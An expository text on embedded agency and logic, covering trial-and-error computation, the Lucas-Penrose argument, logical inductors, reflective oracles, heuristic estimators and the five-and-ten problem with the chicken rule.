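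### Being right without knowing it

So far the agent has never taken back an axiom. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what a machine could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times. The machine's last answer must be correct, but nobody needs to be able to tell that it is the last.

Such a machine can settle the halting problem. When asked whether a program p halts, it answers "p never halts" and starts running p. If p halts, the machine changes its answer to "p halts". It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But while its answer is "p never halts", the machine doesn't know whether it will have to change it.

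A cleverer stopping rule would not remove the doubt. If a program could calculate, for every p, a time after which the answer would never change, we could decide whether p halts by running p until that time. No program can decide this for every p. A rule such as "stop when the answer has stayed the same for a million steps" is easy to follow, but it will be wrong about some programs.

Putnam proved that these machines can decide exactly the questions an ordinary program could decide if it had the answers to the halting problem. They cannot decide, for every program, whether it halts on *every* input. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeatedly applying a limit operation defined by E. Mark Gold yields every function definable in arithmetic. But an agent can't run a limit of limits and wait for the answer to settle,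 because each guess in the outer sequence is the result of an endless process.

An agent could treat its axioms in the same way. It could adopt the axiom "p never halts" for one program p after another, and drop it if p halts. Eventually every true sentence of this form would become a permanent axiom, and every false one would be dropped. The earlier limit doesn't apply, because the agent accepts some false sentences along the way.

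Those mistakes can be serious. If p halts after a billion steps, PA can prove that it does, so adding "p never halts" to PA makes the system inconsistent. The agent could then justify any action until it drops the axiom. It should therefore keep its guesses separate from the axioms it acts on, or assign probabilities to its guesses, as the logical inductors in the next section do.

It also matters which guess the agent starts with. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adds unproved sentences to its axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas objected in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that such a machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence, which is false but never leads to a contradiction. The halting guesser avoids this problem by starting with "p never halts", because if that guess is false, p will eventually halt and expose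 the error. A false guess that p halts might never be exposed. Gödel sentences are also claims that something never happens, so the agent should start by accepting them. For more complicated sentences, there may be no safe starting guess.

### What a teacher adds

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) extends the argument about rewriting to agents that consult an outside source, such as a database, an experiment or a teacher. If an agent can answer every question of some kind by revising itself and consulting the source, then one fixed program with access to the same source can answer them too. This remains true even if the agent revises the part of itself that makes revisions. Self-revision can still make the agent faster, for instance by storing more and more answers that it could already work out slowly.

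A new source of information can extend what the agent can decide. If a source could answer every question about halting, an agent that passed questions to it could decide the halting problem without changing its own code. A finite list of stored answers would not be enough, because a programmer could have put the whole list into the original program. The agent would therefore have to keep consulting the source forever.

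The designers can give the agent the statement that F is consistent as a new axiom, but after any finite number of such additions the agent still has an incomplete formal system.

A source can also supply ordinary facts. Lu proves that if two situations look the same to an agent but require different answers, the agent can't answer correctly in both, however much it computes. The delivery agent can't work out from its axioms whether the river has flooded this morning, but it can find out by reading an accurate gauge.

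### When can the agent dismiss its teacher?

Often an agent needs a teacher only to find out which of many computable rules is the right one. In Lu's example, the teacher has chosen some of the last three bit positions in binary numbers: the 1s, 2s and 4s. Given any number, the teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the bits in the chosen positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible choices, including choosing no positions.

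Suppose the teacher has chosen the 1s and 2s bits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. It might think that three answers are enough to identify three bits, but a teacher who had chosen only the 4s bit would have given the same answers:

| Number | 1s bit | 2s bit | 4s bit | Answer if the choice is 1s and 2s | Answer if the choice is 4s only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
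| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The question about 6 gave no new information. Adding the bits of 3 and 5 column by column, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, gives the bits of 6. The answer for 6 must therefore be the sum of the answers for 3 and 5, which is 0 + 1 = 1, whatever the teacher chose.

If the agent asks about 1 instead, the answer 1 shows that the teacher chose the 1s bit. The answer 0 for the number 3 then shows that the teacher also chose the 2s bit, and the answer 1 for the number 5 shows that the teacher did not choose the 4s bit. The agent now knows the answer for every number, including those it has never asked about, and no longer needs the teacher.

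In general, the agent can be sure of the answer for a number exactly when it can get that number's bits by adding the bits of numbers it has asked about. It no longer needs the teacher once this holds for every number. Three well-chosen questions are enough here, but two are not, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities.

Lu allows the agent to rewrite the program that proposes questions. A protected check rejects any question whose answer the agent can already work out and substitutes one about 1, 2 or 4. However badly the agent rewrites its program, it never needs more than three questions. This guarantee holds only if the teacher makes no mistakes and the agent knows what kinds of rule are possible.

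No program can determine in every case whether the agent needs a teacher. Suppose that instead of three bits, each number n has one feature, which is 1 if a program p halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The teacher's rule is either to answer with this feature or always to answer 0. If p never halts, the two rules agree on every number, so the agent needs no teacher. If p halts, the rules differ on every n large enough for p to halt within n steps, and the agent has to ask about one of those numbers. Determining whether the agent needs the teacher therefore requires determining whether p halts, and no program can do that for every p.

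In practice, an agent may dismiss its teacher on weaker grounds. Lu tested several stopping rules on artificial tasks with 8, 12 or 16 bits, in which nine out of ten questions came from a restricted set. One learner stopped when its predictions on a sample of inputs stopped changing. In 32 percent of 600 trials, it dismissed the teacher while its error rate was above 2 percent. Another learner checked its rule on fresh questions before stopping. It dismissed the teacher in 88 percent of trials, never with an error rate above 2 percent, but needed about 1,033 answers on average. A learner that knew which questions to ask needed only 12 answers and made no errors afterward. Lu's checking method was deliberately simple, so the comparison does not show that statistical checking must require so many answers.

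### Do human minds escape the limit?

Lucas argued that no machine can be a complete model of the mind, because people can always go beyond a formal system. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system F. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G, but a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true, so the person is not that machine.

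One reply to Lucas is to add G to the machine, or to give it a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences. He answered that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. He is right about that, for the same reason that an agent cannot escape incompleteness by adding axioms according to a computable rule.

The difficulty is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's argument shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Rogers and Putnam raised this objection. If a person were a machine that reasoned in F, the second incompleteness theorem would prevent them from proving that F was consistent.

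Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that these contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that people try to correct them when they notice them. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But a machine could also correct its mistakes, and having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us consistent. Proofs from outside a system, such as Gentzen's proof of the consistency of PA, don't settle the matter either, because they rely on further principles whose consistency we can also question.

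The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version of the argument that begins with one's own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, in which a reasoner supposes that a formal system F captures everything she can know by reasoning. She knows that she is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, which contradicts the supposition.

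This version depends even more on self-trust. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proved its own soundness would be inconsistent. The contradiction therefore shows that I cannot both be F and know by reasoning that I am sound, and a defender of machines can give up the second claim. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, argues that Lucas's side can answer this objection, at least if they are intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof.

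The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another way a person could be a machine. The formal system behind human arithmetic might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Emmy, the embedded agent from the first section, can write down the Gödel sentence of F because she can read her own program. But to accept it, she still needs a reason other than a proof in F to believe that F is consistent.

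## How can the agent hold beliefs about what it has not proved?

An agent can have good reasons to rely on its formal system F even though it cannot prove that F is consistent. For example, it may have searched for a contradiction for years and found none. To use such reasons, it needs degrees of belief, which are usually expressed as probabilities. But the standard rules of probability assume that the agent knows everything that follows from its axioms.

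### Why ordinary probability does not help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A short program can compute the digit, but until someone runs it, 10 percent seems a sensible probability. Uncertainty about something that logic settles but nobody has worked out yet is called logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about a hidden coin, which no amount of thinking can remove.

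The standard rules forbid the answer of 10 percent. Let φ be the claim about the digit, and suppose it is true. Then F can prove φ, so it can also prove "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". Under the rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning gives it probability 0. The rules therefore require the agent to be certain about φ before it has computed any digits.

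The usual defense of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can't lose. The agent is safe from all such bookmakers only if it knows every logical fact, which makes the standard too strict for anyone who has to spend time thinking. One could suspend the rule until the agent has proved that A implies B, but the agent would still need a way to choose its probabilities in the meantime.

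More computing power would not solve the problem. Suppose a program could calculate a probability for every sentence of arithmetic, following the standard rules of probability and giving every theorem of PA probability 1. We could then go through the sentences in order and add to PA either the sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given the choices so far. Every finite set of choices would have a probability above zero, so it could not contradict PA. The result would be a consistent, complete extension of PA with axioms that a machine can check, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

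*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives a stronger result for probabilities that also satisfy a condition due to the logician Haim Gaifman. This requires the probability of "B(n) holds for every n" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. A checkable claim about particular numbers has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, and Gaifman's condition extends this to purely arithmetical sentences with "for every" and "there is". A purely arithmetical sentence would therefore have probability 1 exactly when it was true, so a formula defining these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

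### A probability that describes itself

At a workshop in November 2012, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász set aside computing power and asked whether a system could at least have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities. They found that it could, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let P(φ) be the probability that the system actually assigns to φ, and let P\*(φ) be the expression in the system's own language that refers to this number. The reflection condition is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

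if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P\*(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, if the system gives φ a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, it is certain that the probability is in that range. It can make the range arbitrarily narrow, but it may not know the exact number.

This small gap allows for the liar sentence. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is equivalent to P\*(D) < 1/2.

- If P(D) were below 1/2, the system would be certain that P\*(D) < 1/2. It would then be certain of D, so P(D) would be 1.
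- If P(D) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that P\*(D) > 1/2. It would then be certain that D is false, so P(D) would be 0.

This leaves only P(D) = 1/2. The system is then certain that P\*(D) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but it gives equal probability to "below 1/2" and "not below 1/2". If it also had to be certain of the exact value, it would be certain that P\*(D) = 1/2 and therefore that D is false, and the contradiction would return.

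The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that such probabilities exist but gives no way to calculate them. They also obey the standard rules of probability, so every theorem has probability 1 from the start. The scheme therefore handles self-reference but not uncertainty about the digit of π. Fallenstein and Soares found that it also brings back the procrastination paradox.

### Where Löb's theorem fails

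Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic belief. Suppose an agent believes φ when it gives φ a probability of at least 0.9. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be that if the agent is certain of "if I believe φ, then φ", then it believes φ.

Let φ be "0 = 1", which the agent gives probability 0. The reflection condition makes the agent certain that P\*(φ) is below 0.9, and therefore that it does not believe φ. An "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so the agent is certain of "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Yet it does not believe that 0 = 1. As a comment on *Probabilistic Löb theorem* notes, any probabilities with the properties described in the 2013 draft must violate this version of the theorem.

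The agent here can be certain that it does not believe something, whereas a consistent formal system never proves that a sentence has no proof in that system.

When belief replaces proof, the proof of Löb's theorem given earlier fails at the step "if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable". If φ is "0 = 1", L becomes a liar sentence equivalent to P\*(L) < 0.9. Its probability is exactly 0.9, so the agent believes L, but it assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the statement that it believes L.

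Losing Löb's theorem removes the Löbian obstacle, but *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that some results about cooperation between programs that read each other's code depend on the theorem and do not carry over directly to programs with probabilistic beliefs. The agent in the example also does not show trust in itself, since it is certain of "if I believe φ, then φ" only because it knows that it does not believe φ.

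### Oracles that toss a coin

A related idea lets programs predict one another. A program can predict another by running it, but this fails when two programs must each predict the other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) replaces simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. A query specifies a program M, which may itself use the oracle, and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

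*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through a program M that contradicts the oracle. M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability r, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were greater than 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, and the oracle should always answer no. If r were less than 1/2, it should always answer yes. Either case contradicts the assumed r, so r must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

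If a program always halts, the oracle's answers determine the probability that it outputs 1. An agent can ask whether this probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a precise rule for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle answers as though M output 1 with probability q, for some q between 0.3 and 0.5. If a program never halts, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers need not distinguish it from a program that always outputs 1.

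For this reason the oracle is weaker than it may seem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. It also proves that no program can compute a reflective oracle, but that a program can approximate one through a series of guesses that converge to it. As with Putnam's trial-and-error machines, nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs, which an agent with several actions needs. But a real agent has no oracle, so it must form its beliefs with a program it can run.

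### Sentences as shares

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues is a program that assigns probabilities to sentences, including ones it has not proved. It treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day it publishes a table of prices, and a price of 75 cents for a sentence φ means it gives φ a probability of 75 percent that day.

Meanwhile, a slower program proves theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have found every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before the program proves them.

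Traders are programs that test the prices by placing an order each day to buy or sell shares. The market has to accept each order at the published prices. The order may depend on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader's running time may increase each day, but on day n it may grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10, and every later purchase earns another 50 cents. The trader never has more than $5 at risk, but its profit grows without limit. *Logical Induction* calls this exploitation. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no limit while its losses never exceed some fixed amount. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's shares under every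 assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far.

A trader can exploit the market without buying shares in any provable sentence. Suppose a share of Con(PA) costs 20 cents and a share of its negation costs 30 cents. If PA is sound, it can prove neither, but exactly one of them is true, so a trader can pay $5 for ten shares of each and hold shares worth $10. If the prices stayed the same, it could repeat the trade every day.

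A market is a logical inductor if no trader with polynomial running time can exploit it, meaning win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. This is weaker than the old requirement that no bookmaker can profit from the agent, because a bookmaker may still win some money from a logical inductor.

### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

The prices and the orders depend on each other, because a trader sees today's prices before it trades. The algorithm handles this by computing what the trader would do at every possible price. The one restriction is that a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys a whole share at 79.99 cents and sells one at 80 cents, it must place smaller orders at the prices in between.

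Suppose a single trader buys and sells shares in one sentence. At a price of p dollars, it orders 0.8 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. The algorithm looks for a price that stays the same when the order is added to it and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. Here that price is 80 cents, at which the trader does nothing. If a trader wanted to buy at every price, the algorithm would set the price at $1, at which a share can never pay more than it cost.

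With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees a suitable table of prices, because the adjustment is continuous and turns each table of prices into another. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain then never exceeds $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on.

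This makes a market safe against one known trader, but there are infinitely many, so the algorithm combines them into one. It can list all the traders with polynomial running time by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that goes over its limit. The kth trader enters the market on day k, and the algorithm divides that trader's orders by 2ᵏ.

One trader's losses could still cancel another's winnings. So the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every budget of b dollars, where b is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and divides that copy's orders by a further 2ᵇ. It reduces any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget. Together, the copies can then lose at most $2. If some trader on the list could exploit the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget could too, and that copy's unlimited winnings would exceed the other copies' losses. The combined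 trader would then exploit the market as well, but the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than $1. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### What a logical inductor learns

*Logical Induction* proves most of its theorems by describing a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, it shows that prices converge. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices also obey the rules of probability, with sentences that PA can prove at probability 1 and sentences that PA can refute at probability 0.

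A program could be right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 whenever a proof arrives. A logical inductor can do better because it learns patterns. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove it for any particular n, but the proof requires running the program, which may take an enormous number of days. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a dollar.

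An agent could use this to predict the behavior of a successor that it cannot simulate. Suppose the nth sentence is "the successor does no harm on task n", and each sentence is provable, if only by running the successor. For every n past some point, the agent will give the nth sentence a high probability by day n, however long the run would take. The agent cannot tell from the theorem when it has reached that point.

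When there is no pattern to find in a series of sentences, a logical inductor learns how often they are true. Suppose each sentence claims that a certain extremely remote digit of π is a 7. If no fast method can predict these digits, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents, and stays near that until the inductor can work out the digit. The inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n approach a total of $1, even while nobody knows which output is right.

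About 80 percent of the sentences priced near 80 cents will turn out to be true, provided that the proportion of true ones settles down, which it may not. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each block has its own remote digit of π and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Until the digit is known, 50 cents is a fair price for each sentence in the block. But after a large block turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences so far will have been true, and a later block may reverse this. The inductor's record can therefore look terrible for long stretches even though its prices were reasonable.

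A logical inductor also comes to trust PA for practical purposes. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA" approaches 1. An agent can therefore become confident that no proof of a length it is likely to meet will derive a contradiction from F, and a proof in F could not give this kind of support. If a fast program lists inconsistent systems, the inductor also learns to assign a probability near 0 to each one's consistency by the day it appears on the list, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is extremely long. A rule of trusting every system until it fails would support the same confidence in PA, but it would also trust the listed systems until their contradictions were found.

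The price of Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, although it may equal $0 or $1 on particular days. The same is true of every sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence fell toward $0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share, 25 cents on the next and so on. PA can't refute the sentence, so every share might still be worth $1, and the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

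An agent that later adds an axiom ψ can update its existing probabilities instead of starting again. It divides the probability of "φ and ψ" by the probability of ψ to get the probability of φ given ψ. *Logical Induction* proves that the resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for the larger system.

### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Here is what a trader would make on one share at different prices:

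| Price on day n | Is the sentence true? | Gain from buying a share | Gain from selling a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | Yes | 30 cents | −30 cents |
| 79 cents | Yes | 21 cents | −21 cents |
| 80 cents | No | −80 cents | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | No | −90 cents | 90 cents |

Traders would learn to buy if the price were often well below 80 cents and to sell if it were often well above, so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents. A trader who could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other price would still win every day, but it would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, and the algorithm allows only orders that change continuously with the price. Traders who meet this condition can't profit from whether the price is above or below 80 cents, because it ends up too close to 80 cents.

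Sentences must also be true about as often as their prices suggest. Suppose the prices stay close to 80 cents and a trader buys one share of each sentence. The trader gains about 20 cents on each true sentence and loses about 80 cents on each false one. If 80 of the next 100 sentences are true, it gains about $16 and loses about $16, so it breaks even. If 90 of every 100 were true, it would gain about $18 and lose about $8, and could keep making about $10 per hundred sentences forever. The theorem allows the proportion of true sentences to drift, but it must keep returning as close to 80 percent as one likes.

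This sentence's probability of 80 percent reflects a limit on how precisely the traders can respond to a price. Once the day is over, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and see whether the sentence was true. The 2013 scheme relies on similar imprecision, but a logical inductor computes its probabilities and does not have to start with every theorem.

### Trusting later beliefs

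A proof-based agent can't prove in advance that the conclusions of its future proofs will be true. A logical inductor has a weaker kind of confidence in its future beliefs. Suppose the delivery agent has begun a long calculation to find out which of two routes is shorter. It now gives probability 0.3 to φ, the claim that the river route is shorter. Its current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

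To state the theorem exactly, let w be a number that depends on the agent's later probability for φ. It is 0 if that probability is at most p, and 1 if it is at least slightly above p, and it rises steadily in between. Write v(φ) for 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let E be the expected value that the agent calculates now. Then, with an error that shrinks to nothing over time,

E(v(φ) × w) ≥ p × E(w).

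Dividing both sides by E(w) gives the informal version. The theorem would be false if w jumped from 0 to 1, because of sentences like the one in the table. Let φ be the claim that the later probability of φ will be below 0.5. The agent should respond differently in two cases, and a logical inductor does: if it learns that this probability will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false, but if it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it should give φ a probability of about 0.5.

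A related theorem is that the agent doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. Suppose the delivery agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its probability for a claim will be 0.9 tomorrow, and a 40 percent chance that it will be 0.15. Its probability today should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. If today's probability were lower, the agent would already have a reason to raise it.

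This is an advance over the reflection principle because the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will conclude or how it will get there. But the later self must be the same logical inductor on a later day. An agent that replaces its inductor with a different program needs some other reason to trust the new program's probabilities. An agent can also have good beliefs about a successor and still want to change the successor's decision rule, which is a question of stability under self-modification.

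### Slow convergence and high cost

These theorems all describe what happens eventually. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true for any finite number of such days, since a trader can't make unlimited profits in a finite time. An inductor may also take a while to learn basic facts about "and". On day 17, it could give φ a probability of 0.01 but give "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12. An agent therefore can't use these guarantees to judge whether to rely on today's price for a sentence that matters to its next decision.

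A logical inductor also never settles on certainty about a general claim that PA cannot prove, even if it has checked every case so far. If a successor never does harm but PA can't prove this, the price of "it never does harm" may reach $1 on some days but converges to less than $1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can avoid this while keeping certain other basic properties of a logical inductor. The agent can still learn to expect no harm within any computable number of steps, by the same argument as for contradictions in PA.

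The algorithm also requires an extreme amount of computation. It finds its prices by going through possible tables of prices one by one. With only 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ tables. The proof needs only some search that ends, so faster methods may exist. A designer can also reduce the computation by allowing only simpler traders, but this makes the inductor less capable, because it then has to learn only the patterns that those traders can find. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation an inductor needs for a given task.

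Nobody appears to have overcome these limits since. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the 2016 construction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* concludes that it is still unclear how to define a single computable probability function that learns logical facts in a natural way. It suggests trying probabilities over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contradict one another.

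*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a less demanding standard, based on how an agent learns to choose rather than on its probabilities for every sentence. The agent has to keep testing each easily computed hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard, though it too is a condition on an endless series of decisions.

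### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity well without a market or a proof. They tend to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) tries to turn this habit into a method.

Suppose a circuit has three random input bits x, y and z, and outputs 1 if "x and y" and "x and z" both hold. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/16. But both conditions depend on x. Accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. For a large circuit, nobody could check every input, but one could still improve the estimate by finding such dependences one at a time.

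The same habit supports a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ when k is at least 3. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 1971 version by Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam. A rough version starts with the N² or so pairs of numbers a and b between N and 2N. Near Nᵏ, about one number in Nᵏ⁻¹ is a kth power. If the sums behaved like random numbers of their size, about N³⁻ᵏ of them would be kth powers. For k = 4 this is 1/N, and the total over this and all larger ranges is about 2/N. Once someone has checked the small cases, further solutions look very unlikely.

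For k = 3 there are no solutions, but the same estimate gives about the same number each time N doubles, and therefore infinitely many in total. The sums of two cubes are not random numbers, and an estimate that accounted for their structure would have to be much lower. The presumption of independence is a starting point, and the resulting estimate depends on which further arguments the agent has considered.

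A heuristic estimator would be a program that applies such arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) compares it to a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and output an estimate of its value. A logical inductor learns from which sentences turned out to be true, whereas an estimator would use reasons that bear on the particular question.

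This could suit an agent that has to judge a complicated successor. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* addresses questions, such as those about modern machine learning systems, for which formal proof is probably impossible. It also contains the conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has an argument that makes it plausible. If a program could check such arguments, it could list all the sentences that have one. If the conjecture is also true, the list would include every true sentence, even those F cannot prove, but it would also include some false ones, because no program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic.

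There is some reason to hope that an estimator could trust its own later estimates. Löb's proof requires that whatever has a proof provably has one, and that a proof stays valid however much the agent learns. A good argument for an estimate has neither property, since the next argument may lower the estimate. But nobody has yet defined an estimator that meets all the goals, so there is no system for which to prove a self-trust theorem like the one for logical inductors. The estimator would also need a way to avoid being misled by someone who supplies only the arguments that raise an estimate.

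## How can the agent choose when it cannot prove what its actions do?

An agent with good probabilities still has to choose by comparing what would happen under each possible action. If it can read its own program, it may work out in advance which action it will take. To evaluate the alternatives, it then needs to know what would happen if it did something that, as a matter of logic, it will not do. Decision theorists call claims about such cases logical counterfactuals.

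### An agent that acts on proofs

Let A be the action the agent will take and U the utility it will get. Since the agent's program can contain its own description, the agent can reason in F about both. A simple proof-based agent does the following:

1. It searches the proofs in F of up to N symbols for statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u".
2. It compares the utilities it has found for the different actions.
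3. It takes the action with the highest one.

*Embedded Agency* shows how this can fail in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so U is the amount it takes.

The description above leaves open the order of the search. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that the $5 is better, meaning that taking the $5 yields some amount and taking the $10 yields less. If it finds such a proof it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This seems harmless, since the $5 isn't better. But let P be the sentence

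if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0.

F can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find a proof that favors the $5, so it will take the $5.
2. Then U = 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, F proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

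Nothing false has entered F. The agent really does not take the $10, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true, as is "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000". The mistake is to treat the sentence as an answer to the question of what the $10 would have brought. A proof like this is called spurious, because it is valid only thanks to the agent's not taking the action. More thinking makes matters worse, since the agent takes the $10 only if N is too small for it to find the proof. (Because N limits the search, a full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

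An agent that checks short proofs first does better here, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short and the agent finds it early. But if a long, complicated program calculates the payment for the $10 bill, the genuine proof has to trace that program's steps. A spurious proof can avoid this by showing that the agent never takes the $10, so it may be shorter.

The agent could also go through the possible utilities from highest to lowest, looking for a proof that some action yields each one, and take the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it begins with $10. A proof that the $5 bill yields $10 would lead it to take that bill and get $5, so a sound F has no such proof. The agent therefore finds the proof that the $10 bill yields $10 and takes that bill. If F is sound, this agent gets at least the highest utility for which it can find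 a proof. According to a comment on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), no further repair is necessary with unlimited search. With limited search, the agent may not find the proof for the $10, and then it takes the $5.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual fix is the chicken rule. Before considering consequences, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, such as a proof of "A ≠ 10". If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

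If F is consistent, the agent never carries out this threat. If it found a proof of "A ≠ 10", it would take the $10. F could then prove "A = 10" from a record of the run, so F would be inconsistent.

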